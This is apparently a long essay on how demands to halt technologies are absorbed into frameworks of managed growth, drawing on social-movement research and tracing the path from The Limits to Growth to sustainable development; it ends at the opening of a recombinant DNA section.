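# How calls to slow technology become policies for managing its growth

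## What it means for a call to stop to be absorbed, and how to tell whether it changed anything

In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze campaign in the United States called for a halt to the arms race. The arms race continued, but the Reagan administration and the Soviet Union held a round of arms control negotiations. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, the campaign had helped to put those negotiations on the president's agenda.

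A call to slow or stop a technology is absorbed when a government, company or profession responds with a framework, such as a set of guidelines or a review board, that takes up the concerns behind the call and lets the technology go on growing. This has happened repeatedly in the history of technology. The resulting policy is usually one of managed growth, which accepts expansion as the aim and regulates how it happens. Neither term implies that the policy worked or failed, since the framework may prevent more harm than a halt would have, or none at all.

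An invented example shows how absorption differs from defeat, success and compromise. A company wants to put twenty salmon cages in a bay, and the villagers on the shore ask the council to allow none. If the council licenses all twenty and gives the villagers nothing, they have been defeated. If it refuses the licence, they have succeeded. If it licenses eight, the two sides have compromised, because there will be fewer cages, though not as few as the villagers wanted. Their call is absorbed if the council licenses all twenty but attaches a code of practice on waste and puts a villager on the committee that oversees it. The villagers' worry about the seabed has then become official policy, but the bay has as many cages as it would have had anyway.

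A response to a demand is a compromise if it grants some of what was asked for, and absorption if it grants something of a different kind. If the demand is for a ten-year halt, a one-year halt is a compromise, however disappointing, while a safety inspectorate is absorption, however good the inspectors are. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* presents the Townsend Movement as a puzzle about what counts as success, but this test classifies it fairly clearly. From 1934 the movement asked for $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over. It never got that plan, but it influenced the passage of the Social Security Act in 1935. This was a large compromise, because old people had asked for money and some of them got it.

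In real cases, nobody can reliably classify an answer on the day it is given, because a framework's effect can change after everyone has signed it. The villagers end up with what is in effect a compromise if the code on waste turns out to be so strict that the company can afford to run only eight cages, but with a defeat if the company later persuades the council to drop the code.

### Who gets in, and what they get

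Sociologists have studied parts of this problem since the 1940s, mostly as co-optation. Philip Selznick popularized the term with a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for regional development. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to head off a threat to that organization's stability or survival. The definition includes the leaders' motive but not what the newcomers achieve, and in principle people who sit on a policy-making body can change the policy. On Betz's account, Selznick also thought that leaders cannot run an organization by control alone and must make concessions and commitments to win consent. Co-optation in this original sense can therefore require leaders to give something up.

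Most people now use the word more narrowly, for challengers who gain recognition or a role in decisions without gaining what they asked for. That matches one of four outcomes that the sociologist William Gamson set out in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) explains that the four outcomes combine two measures of success. The first is acceptance, or whether the group's antagonists came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. The second is new advantages, or whether the people the group spoke for gained anything during the challenge or its aftermath. A group can achieve both, only the first, only the second, or neither.

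| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

Preemption is the least familiar of the four. In the bay, it would mean that the council cut the number of cages without ever answering the villagers' letters. Co-optation would mean that the villagers got the seat on the committee but the number of cages stayed at twenty.

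*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49 per cent of Gamson's groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. That is 26 of the 53 groups, which fall under full response or preemption. The other 27 fall under co-optation or collapse. Gamson did not look very far into how many of those 27 were co-opted. Giugni notes that the book's statistical work mostly treats acceptance and advantages separately and makes little use of the four categories.

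Absorption does not fit neatly into any one of the boxes, for two reasons. First, unlike co-optation, which happens to people, absorption happens to a demand, so a company can write a safety code that answers its critics point by point without ever speaking to one of them. Second, "new advantages" is an awkward measure for a campaign that wants somebody else to stop doing something. The code on waste is a new advantage for a villager who mainly wanted a clean seabed, but not for one who wanted an empty bay.

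Campaigns to stop a technology tend to include both people who want it stopped and people who want it made safe and see the call for a halt as a way to get attention. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* warns that a movement's goals are often vague, that factions may disagree about them, and that they shift as opportunities and obstacles appear. If the response is a framework for managing the technology, those who wanted safety can honestly call it a victory while those who wanted a halt call it a sell-out. Evidence about the framework won't settle their argument, because they wanted different things when they made the same demand. The fairest way to judge the outcome is to compare it with what the demand said at the time and to note which of its backers were satisfied with the response.

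Gamson's results probably can't predict with any confidence which demands get absorbed. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, which ought to favour a campaign that wants one technology stopped. But groups that tried to displace their opponents did worse, and a firm with only one product may well take "stop" as a demand for its own removal. Later scholars also objected that trade unions made up a large part of the sample and that one group's success could depend on the fate of another. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 groups and found that organization and tactics had no effect on success and that broad national crises mattered instead. Others reanalysed the data with better statistics and largely agreed with Gamson. Gamson's four categories have lasted better than the findings and are useful here as vocabulary.

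A table with four boxes cannot show the order in which things happen. Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen (2005) tried to show that order in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, which divides the history of community mediation into four stages with several steps in each. The movement began in the United States in the late 1970s. Its founders thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive to people's needs, and they wanted neighbours to settle disputes with the help of trained volunteers, under local control. Over the following quarter-century, the movement built up a working relationship with the court system it had set out to replace, and it became partly co-opted.

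Thinking in stages is useful because an institution can take over a movement's words early and with little effort, and take over its programme only later, once the shared words have made the two sides sound alike. A court that sends its minor cases to "mediation" is using the movement's term, but it has not accepted local control. If the court goes on to set the timetable and the training requirements, local control may disappear. Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it. For example, a mediation centre that turns down referrals from the court may have few disputes to mediate. Coy and Hedeen built the model on a single movement and offer it to students of others "in whole or in part", which seems the right degree of confidence. For technology, the lesson is to check whether officials or companies who start to talk like their critics have changed anything besides their language.

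### Promises not kept, and promises kept that miss the goal

Co-optation concerns who takes part in agreeing on a policy. The standard idea for describing what happens to the policy afterwards is decoupling, a gap between a policy and practice, or between a practice and the goal it is meant to serve.

The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why formal structures such as departments, procedures and written policies had spread so widely when research kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They argued that organizations adopt such structures largely because other people expect them to. A firm with a safety department looks responsible and modern, and this legitimacy brings it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the department makes anything safer. In the paper's own example, as safety and pollution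 become public issues, and professions and programmes grow up around them, organizations take on those programmes and professions.

The structure an organization is expected to have may interfere with its work. Enforcing every written rule would harm the work, but abandoning the rules would cause the organization to lose legitimacy. So managers keep the rules while letting the work depart from them, and they limit inspection because close inspection would document the gap. They rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". Decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's account, does not require anyone to lie, because everyone involved can believe the policy is working as long as nobody looks closely.

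In the bay example, the code of practice requires a diver to inspect the seabed under each cage every month. By the second year there is a gap between policy and practice, because the company is filling in the forms from the shore instead of sending divers, who are expensive and would have to work in rough winter conditions.

In a variation on this example, the divers go down every month, log what they find, and find the seabed under the cages in good order. But the current carries the waste round the headland into the next cove, where the code requires no inspection and the shellfish are dying. The company has kept every promise it made. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call this a gap between means and ends, and argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that it has become the more common and more consequential kind of gap. As outside pressure for accountability has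 grown, organizations have found it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out, so they carry it out even in areas where nobody can really tell whether doing so helps. Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to develop more complex internal structures, go through one reform after another, and divert resources from their core goals.

Stricter rules are the obvious remedy when companies break the promises in a safety framework, but they may make the framework less likely to achieve its purpose. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels on fish, timber and coffee. These standards operate in what the paper calls opaque fields, where observers struggle to see what companies are doing, work out what causes what, and measure the results. Because opacity makes cheating easy, the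 people who run a standard write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and circulate best practices, and compliance improves. But uniform rules suit places where the same action always has the same effect, which is seldom true in an opaque field. A fish farm that is required to inspect the seabed under its cages will do so, but it has no reason to use its judgement about the next cove, and the rule may even discourage it from doing so.

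Wijen thinks designers can soften this trade-off but not remove it, for example by getting companies to adopt the goal as their own and by allowing different versions of a standard for different conditions. Wijen cites studies that found such standards had a benefit, one that found a modest benefit, and others that found no effect or a negative one. These mixed results are a reason not to assume in advance that voluntary frameworks are a sham, or that a framework works because companies follow it.

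### Five questions to put to any framework

To tell whether a framework brought real change, we have to look beyond its wording and the sincerity of the people who wrote it. The five questions below are a reasonably good way to do this, and they apply equally well to weapons treaties and company safety policies.

1. Did the growth asked about slow? The evidence is a count, in the unit of the original demand, over enough years to show the trend before the framework as well as after it. Depending on the case, that means reactors, warheads or the computing power that goes into training an AI model.
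2. Did the framework stop anything its owner wanted to do? The owner is the organization that adopted the framework and has to live under it. A good answer names a project that the owner cancelled, delayed or altered, and adds some sign, such as a budget or a draft announcement, that the owner had wanted to go ahead.
3. Who can enforce or change it? Much of the answer lies in the text: who inspects, what the penalties are, whose signature is enough for an amendment. A record of somebody using those powers against the owner's wishes is better evidence than the text.
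4. Did it tighten or loosen? This calls for successive versions side by side, with attention to thresholds, deadlines, exemptions and places where "must" has turned into "should".
5. Was the reason new evidence about the risk, or cost and competition? The dates help here. A study that came out before the change can have caused it, and one that came out afterwards cannot. The reasons that people gave at the time, especially in private, count for more than the reasons they gave later.

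It is hard to tell whether a framework has slowed growth, because growth can also slow for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or a fall in demand. Researchers who study protest face a similar problem. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, attributes it to causal complexity, since interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties all act on a policy at the same time as the movement does. A comparison, say between firms that joined a programme and similar firms that did not, is stronger evidence than any amount of narrative, but usually none is available.

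Asking whether a framework stopped anything has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a real effect. If a rule is strict and well known, managers will not propose projects it forbids, and the record will show no refusals. The lack of refusals is therefore evidence against a framework only when there is some reason to think that forbidden projects would otherwise have been proposed. It is strong evidence when, over the same period, the framework's owner carried out everything it had announced beforehand.

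The evidence doesn't show that voluntary measures are worthless because they lack enforcement, but Wijen observes that sustainability standards work better alongside other arrangements, such as legislation. Frequent revision is little evidence by itself that a framework has become stricter. A fourth edition twice as long as the first may be stricter, or it may be an example of the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell describe.

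The answers can also conflict. A framework might block several projects, be subject to an independent inspector, and tighten whenever the evidence worsens, while the industry it governs doubles in size. In that case the demand to slow down has certainly been absorbed, but the framework has still changed how people behave. At the other extreme, a framework has changed only the wording if it has stopped nothing, its owner can rewrite it at will, and its only revisions have loosened it under pressure from competitors. Most real cases fall between these two.

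A sixth question, whether the world became safer, matters most, but for most technologies nobody can answer it directly. The harms that led people to ask for a halt were often rare catastrophes or events that had never happened, and a few decades without one prove little. Researchers can do better where harm is frequent enough to count. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to move on from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect society and the environment. Two of the programmes below allow something close to that. For the rest, the five questions are a substitute, and a framework could do well on all of them while guarding against the wrong danger.

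### When loosening a rule is the right decision

Loosening a framework does not prove that it was hollow, though critics tend to treat it as proof. People usually write the first rules for a new technology when they know least about it, and a cautious person who knows little will write them for something near the worst plausible case. If the risk then proves smaller, the same caution supports a weaker rule.

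Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and fully prevents a type of accident that would do £5 billion of damage. Experts first put the chance of that accident at 1 per cent a year, which makes the expected damage £50 million a year, five times the cost of the safeguard. Later experiments lower the estimate to one in 10,000. The expected damage is now £500,000 a year, and the safeguard costs twenty times what it saves. The money spent on keeping it could instead go towards reducing a larger danger. Scientists and companies will also be slower to accept a precaution if they know it can never be withdrawn.

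The argument depends on where the lower estimate came from. A run of years without an accident is weak evidence for it. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, ten years without an accident would occur about 90 per cent of the time even with no safeguard (0.99 to the power of ten). If the true risk were one in 10,000 a year, they would occur about 99.9 per cent of the time. Because ten years without an accident are likely in either case, they barely help to tell the two risks apart. They help even less if the safeguard was in place throughout, since it would have prevented accidents whatever the underlying risk was.

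A test helps if it could have come out badly, as with an experiment designed to produce the feared effect or a measurement of the mechanism that was supposed to cause it. It also matters who interprets the results, because the organization that pays for a safeguard has a standing reason to find it unnecessary, and may reach that conclusion in good faith. One useful sign is whether it has ever tightened its rules when the evidence went the other way. If its reading of the science has only ever saved it money, cost is probably influencing that reading.

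### The problem of selected cases

The most serious weakness in any argument about absorption is the choice of examples. Writers who have noticed the pattern tend to remember cases in which a dramatic call for a halt led to a conference and a set of guidelines while the technology kept growing. They overlook demands that were refused outright, which left no framework to write about, and demands that succeeded, which are classed as bans. In a sample chosen this way, calls to stop would appear to end in frameworks even if few of them did.

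Gamson drew his 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had existed, so the 49 per cent is a meaningful rate, whatever the study's other flaws. No comparable list exists of all the demands to slow or stop a technology, so researchers can't sample them the same way.

A second weakness, which makes the first one worse, is that "framework" is a broad term. Nearly every outcome short of a total halt involves some procedure or committee, so a determined writer could describe most compromises, and a fair number of successes, as absorption by focusing on whatever kept growing. To guard against this, the fixed definition and the five questions make it possible for a case to count against the theory.

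The cases below include two voluntary safety programmes whose effects researchers have measured, so the result does not depend on how one tells the story. Another case began as a partial limit on a group of chemicals, which a sceptic would have called absorption at the time, and grew into a ban. The cases are few and hand-picked, and they are not fully independent, since the people who wrote a later framework may well have studied an earlier one. They can show what the frameworks that did restrain somebody had that the others lacked, but not how often a call to stop ends in managed growth.

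## Limits to growth and the turn to sustainable development

The broadest demand in these cases was for industrial growth itself to stop. It came in 1972 with the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a short book for general readers about a computer model of the world. The Club was an association of business leaders, academics and scientists, and a team of seventeen under Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model. According to *The Sustainable Society*, a history of the ideas of team member Jørgen Randers, the industrialist Aurelio Peccei and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the project. A public relations firm promoted the book, 1,200 world leaders received free copies, and it sold nine million copies over the years.

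### What the model did and what the book asked for

The model tracked population, food production, industrialization, pollution and the consumption of nonrenewable resources. All five were growing exponentially, meaning that each grew by a percentage of what was already there. The team gave a rule of thumb for such growth: dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the number of years a quantity takes to double. They also asked on what day a lily would cover half a pond if it doubled in size every day and covered the whole pond on the thirtieth. The answer is the twenty-ninth, which leaves the pond's owner one day to act.

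Two feedback loops drove the growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more output to invest in further capital. The team concluded that if nothing changed, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

The team then tested remedies. When they held population constant from 1975 but let capital grow, income per person rose sharply until resources ran short. Holding capital constant as well, from 1985, prevented the collapse, although shortages eventually cut output. Keeping the world stable required several other changes, including cutting resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels. Average income in that world was about $1,800 a head, roughly what Europeans then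 had and three times the world average. In one pair of runs, waiting from 1975 to 2000 to introduce the policies used up about as many resources as the earlier start consumed by 2100.

The book therefore called for what the team named global equilibrium, in which births equal deaths and new investment only replaces capital that wears out. The team did not expect this to happen suddenly. In a commentary at the end, the Club of Rome's executive committee asked the rich countries to move first and "encourage a deceleration in the growth of their own material output", while helping poorer countries to grow faster. Education, art, research and other activities that used few resources could still expand indefinitely. Tonnes of material and pollution are therefore a fairer test of the demand than gross domestic product (GDP), which can also grow through these activities.

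### How far officials took it up

At least one senior official wanted Europe to abandon growth as its aim. As Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo recount in *In search of lost time* (2015), Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture, wrote to the president of the European Commission in 1972 proposing that Europe stop maximizing its gross national product and pursue "Gross National Happiness" instead. A month later the president resigned and Mansholt succeeded him. At a seminar in France, Mansholt said the central question was how to reach a zero-growth economy, and he worried about the vested interests that wanted growth to continue forever. He held the presidency for less than a year, and the member states kept growth as their aim.

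In June 1972 governments met in Stockholm for the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment. They called for the creation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and gave states the main burden of planning and regulation. They promised to look after the environment, which they could at least try to do without agreeing to stop economic growth. Principle 21 of the *Stockholm Declaration* affirms that states have the "sovereign right to exploit their own resources" under their own environmental policies, provided that they do no damage beyond their borders. Principle 8 calls economic and social development essential. The text therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo, who treat Stockholm as official backing for the idea of limits.

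In October 1974, UNEP and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, held a symposium at Cocoyoc in Mexico. The participants adopted a statement, which the UN circulated as *The Cocoyoc Declaration* (1974). It set two boundaries: an "inner limit" of basic human needs that every society should meet, and the "outer limits" of what the planet could bear. The declaration rejected the idea of "growth first, justice in the distribution of benefits later" and denied that poor countries had to repeat the history of rich ones. It called the alternative "ecodevelopment", a term that Ignacy Sachs, a UN consultant, had suggested for development that respected poor countries' right to develop but stayed within what ecosystems could support.

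Even this was still quite different from the demand of 1972. The declaration kept the outer limits, but the participants cared at least as much about who grew, and on whose terms, as about whether anyone should stop growing. In a later account of the meeting, *In Defence of the Earth*, the United Nations credited Cocoyoc with "development without destruction", a phrase that does not mention limits. The declaration also had no binding force, as the editors of a Spanish edition, UNEP/UNCTAD's *Declaración de Cocoyoc* (1974), noted.

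Sachs recalled in a 1994 interview that Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, rejected the whole declaration within days, in a three-foot-long cable to the heads of UNEP and UNCTAD. Johan Galtung, one of the symposium's two rapporteurs, tells the same story in *The Cocoyoc Declaration* (2010). Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo infer that the cable in effect vetoed the word "ecodevelopment" in official forums, where its use soon declined.

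The cable probably existed, since two people close to the meeting remembered it, though they told the story 20 and 36 years later. It is less clear what the cable proves, because State Department cables normally carry the secretary's name, whoever drafts them. Washington also had plenty to dislike in the declaration besides limits. Its final passage accuses an "international power structure" of using embargoes, subversion and torture to keep countries from choosing their own path. An American diplomat could have rejected that without having any view on whether growth must end.

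### Growth becomes the remedy

In 1983 the UN General Assembly set up the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had been both environment minister and prime minister of Norway. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, is commonly called the Brundtland report. It made the term "sustainable development" famous, defining it as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

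The commissioners reversed the argument of 1972. They wrote that poverty is "a major cause and effect of global environmental problems", because people with no alternatives overwork the soil and cut down the forest. Their remedy was "a new era of economic growth", and "reviving growth" comes first in their list of objectives. They answered the earlier book almost directly by writing that growth "has no set limits in terms of population or resource use" beyond which disaster lies, though they added a few lines later that there are "ultimate limits".

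The commissioners based their growth rates on a calculation about poverty. In a country where half the people live below the poverty line, reducing that share to a tenth takes 18 to 24 years if income per person grows by 3 per cent a year, and 51 to 70 years if it grows by 1 per cent. The shorter time in each range assumes that a quarter of the richest fifth's extra income goes to everybody else. They therefore wanted income per person to grow by at least 3 per cent a year. Because populations were also rising, national economies had to grow by about 6 per cent a year in Africa and West Asia, 5.5 per cent in Latin America and 5 per cent in the rest of developing Asia.

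The figure for rich countries, 3–4 per cent, was a forecast, and also the minimum that international lenders thought necessary if those countries were to help the world economy expand. The commissioners did not set it as a target, writing only that such rates "could be environmentally sustainable" if industry kept moving towards activities that use less material and energy. But elsewhere in the report they asked for "more rapid economic growth in both industrial and developing countries", whereas the Club of Rome had asked the rich countries to slow down first.

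The World Commission called inequality the planet's main environmental problem and wanted the affluent to live within the planet's ecological means, so it would be unfair to say that it simply blamed the poor. Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo quote Brundtland's foreword as saying that poverty puts "unprecedented pressures" on land, water and forests, but in the full passage she also blames uneven development and population growth.

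The word "sustainable", which critics of growth had used to argue for limits, became part of the case for continued growth. In 1972 the modellers used it for a world in which population and capital had stopped growing. Randers coined the phrase "sustainable society" in 1974, according to *The Sustainable Society*. By 1987 Brundtland was calling for growth that was "forceful and at the same time socially and environmentally sustainable".

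### What 3.5 per cent a year requires

At 3.5 per cent growth a year, the middle of the range for rich countries, an economy doubles in about 20 years by the rule of 70. The total damage it does equals its output multiplied by the damage per unit of output, so if output doubles, damage per unit must halve to keep the total constant. This requires damage per unit to fall by about 3.4 per cent a year (1 − 1/1.035).

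That only holds total damage steady. To halve it over the same 20 years, damage per unit would have to fall to a quarter of its starting level, or by about 6.7 per cent a year. If the economy grew at 5.5 per cent a year, damage per unit would have to fall by 5.2 per cent a year just to keep the total constant.

The fall in damage per unit of output also has to continue for as long as the growth does. The stable world in *The Limits to Growth* relied on a one-off cut of three-quarters in resource use and pollution per unit of output. Growth of 3.5 per cent a year would cancel a cut of that size in 40 years. The World Commission thought the world economy could grow five- to tenfold in half a century. Damage per unit would then have to fall by 80 to 90 per cent to keep total damage from rising. Such a fall is possible for a particular pollutant, as it was for the ozone-destroying chemicals covered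 by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but it is a very large assumption to make about everything an economy does at once.

### The wording from Rio to Rio+20

Later summits continued to support growth but became vaguer about its limits. Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo trace this change in the language of four of the main texts. At the Earth summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments called for an "open international economic system" that would bring growth and sustainable development to all countries. They warned against environmental measures that restrict trade without justification. They agreed that polluters should pay, but without distorting international trade.

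At the Johannesburg summit in 2002, governments promised to work together to benefit from the opening of markets. The plan they attached refers repeatedly to World Trade Organization rules. Incentives for green investment, for instance, had to avoid trade-distorting measures inconsistent with those rules. In 2011 UNEP, which was created as a result of the Stockholm conference, published a report of more than 600 pages on the "green economy". It described the idea of an inescapable trade-off between environmental sustainability and economic progress as perhaps the most widespread "myth" in the field.

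The last of the four was Rio+20, in 2012. During the preparations, delegates widely discussed "planetary boundaries", a 2009 proposal by Johan Rockström and colleagues to define the levels of human pressure beyond which large-scale environmental disruption becomes a real possibility. It was the closest idea to the outer limits of Cocoyoc that the UN had considered in decades, and the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, supported it. But the negotiators left every reference to it out of the final declaration, which argues for economic growth in its fourth article and in 22 others.

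### What a review of documents can establish

Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo compared how the summit declarations and most influential policy reports from 1972 to 2012 present the relation between growth and the environment, and what roles they give to states and markets. They found three changes. The documents first presented growth as a threat to the environment and later as good for it. They shifted from direct public regulation to market instruments such as tradable permits. Their tone also changed from political to technical. The governments at Stockholm condemned apartheid and colonial oppression in 1972, while UNEP assured policymakers in 2011 that a green economy favours no political perspective over another.

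The first of these changes is clear enough in the texts that a reader with the opposite politics would surely find it too. The two researchers openly start from the view that an economy cannot keep growing physically on a finite planet. They probably overstate the contrast a little, because they read Stockholm as more hostile to growth than it was. They also concentrate on declarations, but treaties may be a better guide to what governments will do, and at Rio in 1992 governments opened treaties on climate and biodiversity for signature.

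The study is much weaker on causes. Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo connect the change to the economic crises of the 1970s, the rise of Reagan and Thatcher, and the later fall in the prices of oil and other raw materials. These fit the dates, but so do the debt crisis, the stagnation of Africa and Latin America, and a decade of criticism of the 1972 model. A reading of documents has no comparison case, such as a set of similar countries that escaped the free-market turn, so it cannot show which of these mattered.

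### Three explanations for the reversal

In *Could "degrowth" have the same fate as "sustainable development"?* (2021), the Greek political scientist Nikos Trantas sees the turn to sustainable development as a ruling order protecting itself. He calls it a "passive revolution", a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Gramsci used it for changes such as the unification of Italy, in which those in power reorganized society and met some popular demands, but in small steps and without letting the public lead. On this view, governments adopt the environmental demands that fit with continued capital accumulation and neutralize the rest. Trantas accepts that the resulting policies may do some good.

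The idea of passive revolution accounts well for what survived from Cocoyoc. The official language included basic needs and future generations but left out the complaint about the international power structure. The idea is also broader than co-optation, because opponents need not gain a role in making decisions. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against it, since a large reform can be read as clever assimilation and a small one as tokenism. It also fits *The Limits to Growth* rather badly, because a passive revolution needs a threat from below, and this demand came from a club of businessmen and professors with an industrialist's money and a publicity firm.

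*Of Limits and Growth*, by the historian Stephen Macekura, describes sustainable development as a kind of bargain between environmentalists and poorer countries. It begins with Western conservationists such as Russell Train, an American judge who hunted big game in East Africa in the 1950s and came home afraid of what independent African governments would do to the colonial game reserves. When rich countries later proposed environmental agreements, poorer ones accused them of neo-imperialism and asked for aid and compensation. By the late 1970s, the leaders of the large environmental organizations had come to support eradicating poverty, and economic development as a political right, in a compromise they called "sustainable development".

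Poorer countries had good reason to want growth. Many of their people lacked food and clean water, and a worldwide halt would have preserved the gap between them and richer countries, as the Club of Rome itself had warned. The commission's calculations about growth and poverty have also held up reasonably well. The World Bank estimates that the share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from well over a third in 1990 to about a tenth in the mid-2020s. Rapid growth in Asia, above all in China, accounted for most of the decline.

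The bargain explains less about the rich countries, which did not need growth to meet basic needs. Denmark shows both sides of the bargain. According to *The Brundtland Report in Denmark* (Dahl, 2024), parliament decided in 1988 to raise foreign aid gradually towards 1 per cent of national product, and a year later it backed an action plan on the Brundtland report's recommendations by 105 votes to 15. The Danes were willing to pay, but the education minister, Bertel Haarder, had already told newspaper readers that, thanks to the report, "we know" that the path to a better environment goes through balanced growth. The journalist Knud Vilby accused him of fudging the report's recommendations.

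The remaining explanation is that the 1972 model was wrong and the commission corrected it. Economists had objected from the start that it took too little account of prices and invention. Robert Solow argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers move to substitutes. He wrote in 1974 that the world can "get along without natural resources" if substitution is very easy, a condition people tend to forget. In 1992 William Nordhaus reported that such criticisms had convinced many that technology and markets would keep scarcity from seriously slowing growth. Before publication, some readers of the Club of Rome's draft had also pointed to new technology and undiscovered deposits, and the Club had replied that these would only postpone the crisis.

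The critics seem to have been right about minerals. The World Commission noted that even the older studies had foreseen no shortage until well into the twenty-first century, and that consumption of most metals had since grown much less than those studies assumed. It placed the ultimate limits instead in energy and in the biosphere's capacity to absorb by-products such as carbon dioxide.

But Solow's mechanism does not work for pollution. A copper mine's owner raises the price as the ore runs out, whereas nobody charges for using the atmosphere unless a government requires it. The correction was a sound reason to worry less about running out of metals, but not to expect that growth would solve pollution. For carbon dioxide, it arguably strengthened the case for limits.

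### What happened to resources and emissions

Resource use and emissions kept rising through the first decades. Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo cite figures showing that between 1980 and 2008 global use of fossil fuels rose by 60 per cent, use of metals by 89 per cent and greenhouse gas emissions by 42 per cent. UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* puts total material extraction at about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 and more than 106 billion in 2024. World output grew about fivefold over the same years, so each unit of output came to need roughly 30 per cent less material. That is an improvement of well under 1 per cent a year, and holding total extraction steady would have required about 3 per cent.

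The record on carbon dioxide is more mixed. The *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al.) projected that emissions from fossil fuels and cement would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, up 1.1 per cent on the year before. The figure for 1987 was roughly 21 billion. But the paper also counted 35 countries whose emissions had fallen over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before that. Economists call this pattern "decoupling", a sense of the word unrelated to the gap between policy and practice. Britain roughly halved the greenhouse gases emitted on its territory between 1990 and 2022, while its economy grew by nearly 80 per cent.

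The usual objection, which Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo made in 2015, is that rich countries clean up by moving their factories abroad. Vogel and Hickel, both critics of growth, allowed for this in *Is Green Growth Happening?* (2023) by counting emissions from the goods people consume, wherever those goods are made. They still found that emissions fell as output rose in 11 of 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, so outsourcing is not the whole explanation. But at the rates they had achieved, these 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent.

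Economists in the 1990s had predicted something like this pattern, in which damage rises with income up to a point and then falls. Some rich countries have passed the peak for carbon emissions, but much of humanity lives where emissions are still rising, and the global total depends on both. Falls in a country's total material use, including imports, are rarer and less secure than falls in its carbon emissions.

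Researchers have also returned to the 1972 model, whose original warning covered the hundred years to 2072. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared recent data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. In one of the two that fitted best, plentiful resources let growth continue until pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid innovation avoids the worst outcomes, although industrial growth still ends. The two scenarios diverge only around the present, so a good fit to past data does not show which one we are following. Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to newer data in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023) and again found overshoot and collapse, with somewhat later peaks. But the refitted model keeps the original structure, which is what the economists objected to.

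### The five questions

Growth in material use and carbon dioxide emissions, measured in tonnes, did not slow. Population growth has slowed, from 2.1 per cent a year in 1970 to under 1 per cent, mainly because people chose to have fewer children as their lives changed. Rich economies have also grown more slowly than the 3–4 per cent a year that the Brundtland commission expected, although their governments tried throughout to make them grow faster.

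The summit declarations do not forbid any particular project. The best evidence on whether the framework stopped anything the signing governments wanted to do comes from lenders. Macekura shows that environmental groups won legal and political means of holding the World Bank and the US government to account for the ecological effects of what they financed. The World Bank's loan for the Sardar Sarovar dam in India ended early, in 1993, after a critical independent review, but India completed the dam without it.

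**Who can enforce or change it?** Nobody can enforce the declarations, and any government can interpret "sustainable" as it likes, as Haarder did. National environmental laws can be enforced, but the parliaments that pass them can also repeal them.

International statements became less restrictive about growth from the Cocoyoc Declaration onwards, and negotiators at Rio+20 removed the one proposal that would have restored the idea of limits. Over the same period, many countries tightened their own rules on pollution and, later, on carbon emissions.

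The shift came partly from new evidence about the risk and partly from concerns about cost and competition. Solow's argument and the figures on metals came before 1987 and could have influenced the commission. The studies that found damage falling as incomes rise date from 1993 onwards, so they can only have supported a decision already made. The commissioners said they wanted to revive growth mostly because of the poverty and stagnation of the 1980s, which is a humane reason but still one about cost. When planetary boundaries were dropped in 2012, there was no comparable new evidence that the danger had shrunk.

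## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to laboratory guidelines

Molecular biologists stopped some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, before anyone had been harmed, and waited to resume them until they had agreed on rules. No government had paused economic growth in this way while it considered the Club of Rome's warning. By the summer of 1981, the biologists' rules no longer covered most recombinant DNA work.

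Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. They cut the DNA with an enzyme that leaves short "sticky" ends, so pieces with matching ends can join. One piece is usually a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), which can enter a living cell and multiply there. The host cell, most often the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, then copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. It may also use the gene to make a protein, which is how bacteria produce human insulin.

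### From one telephone call to a worldwide pause

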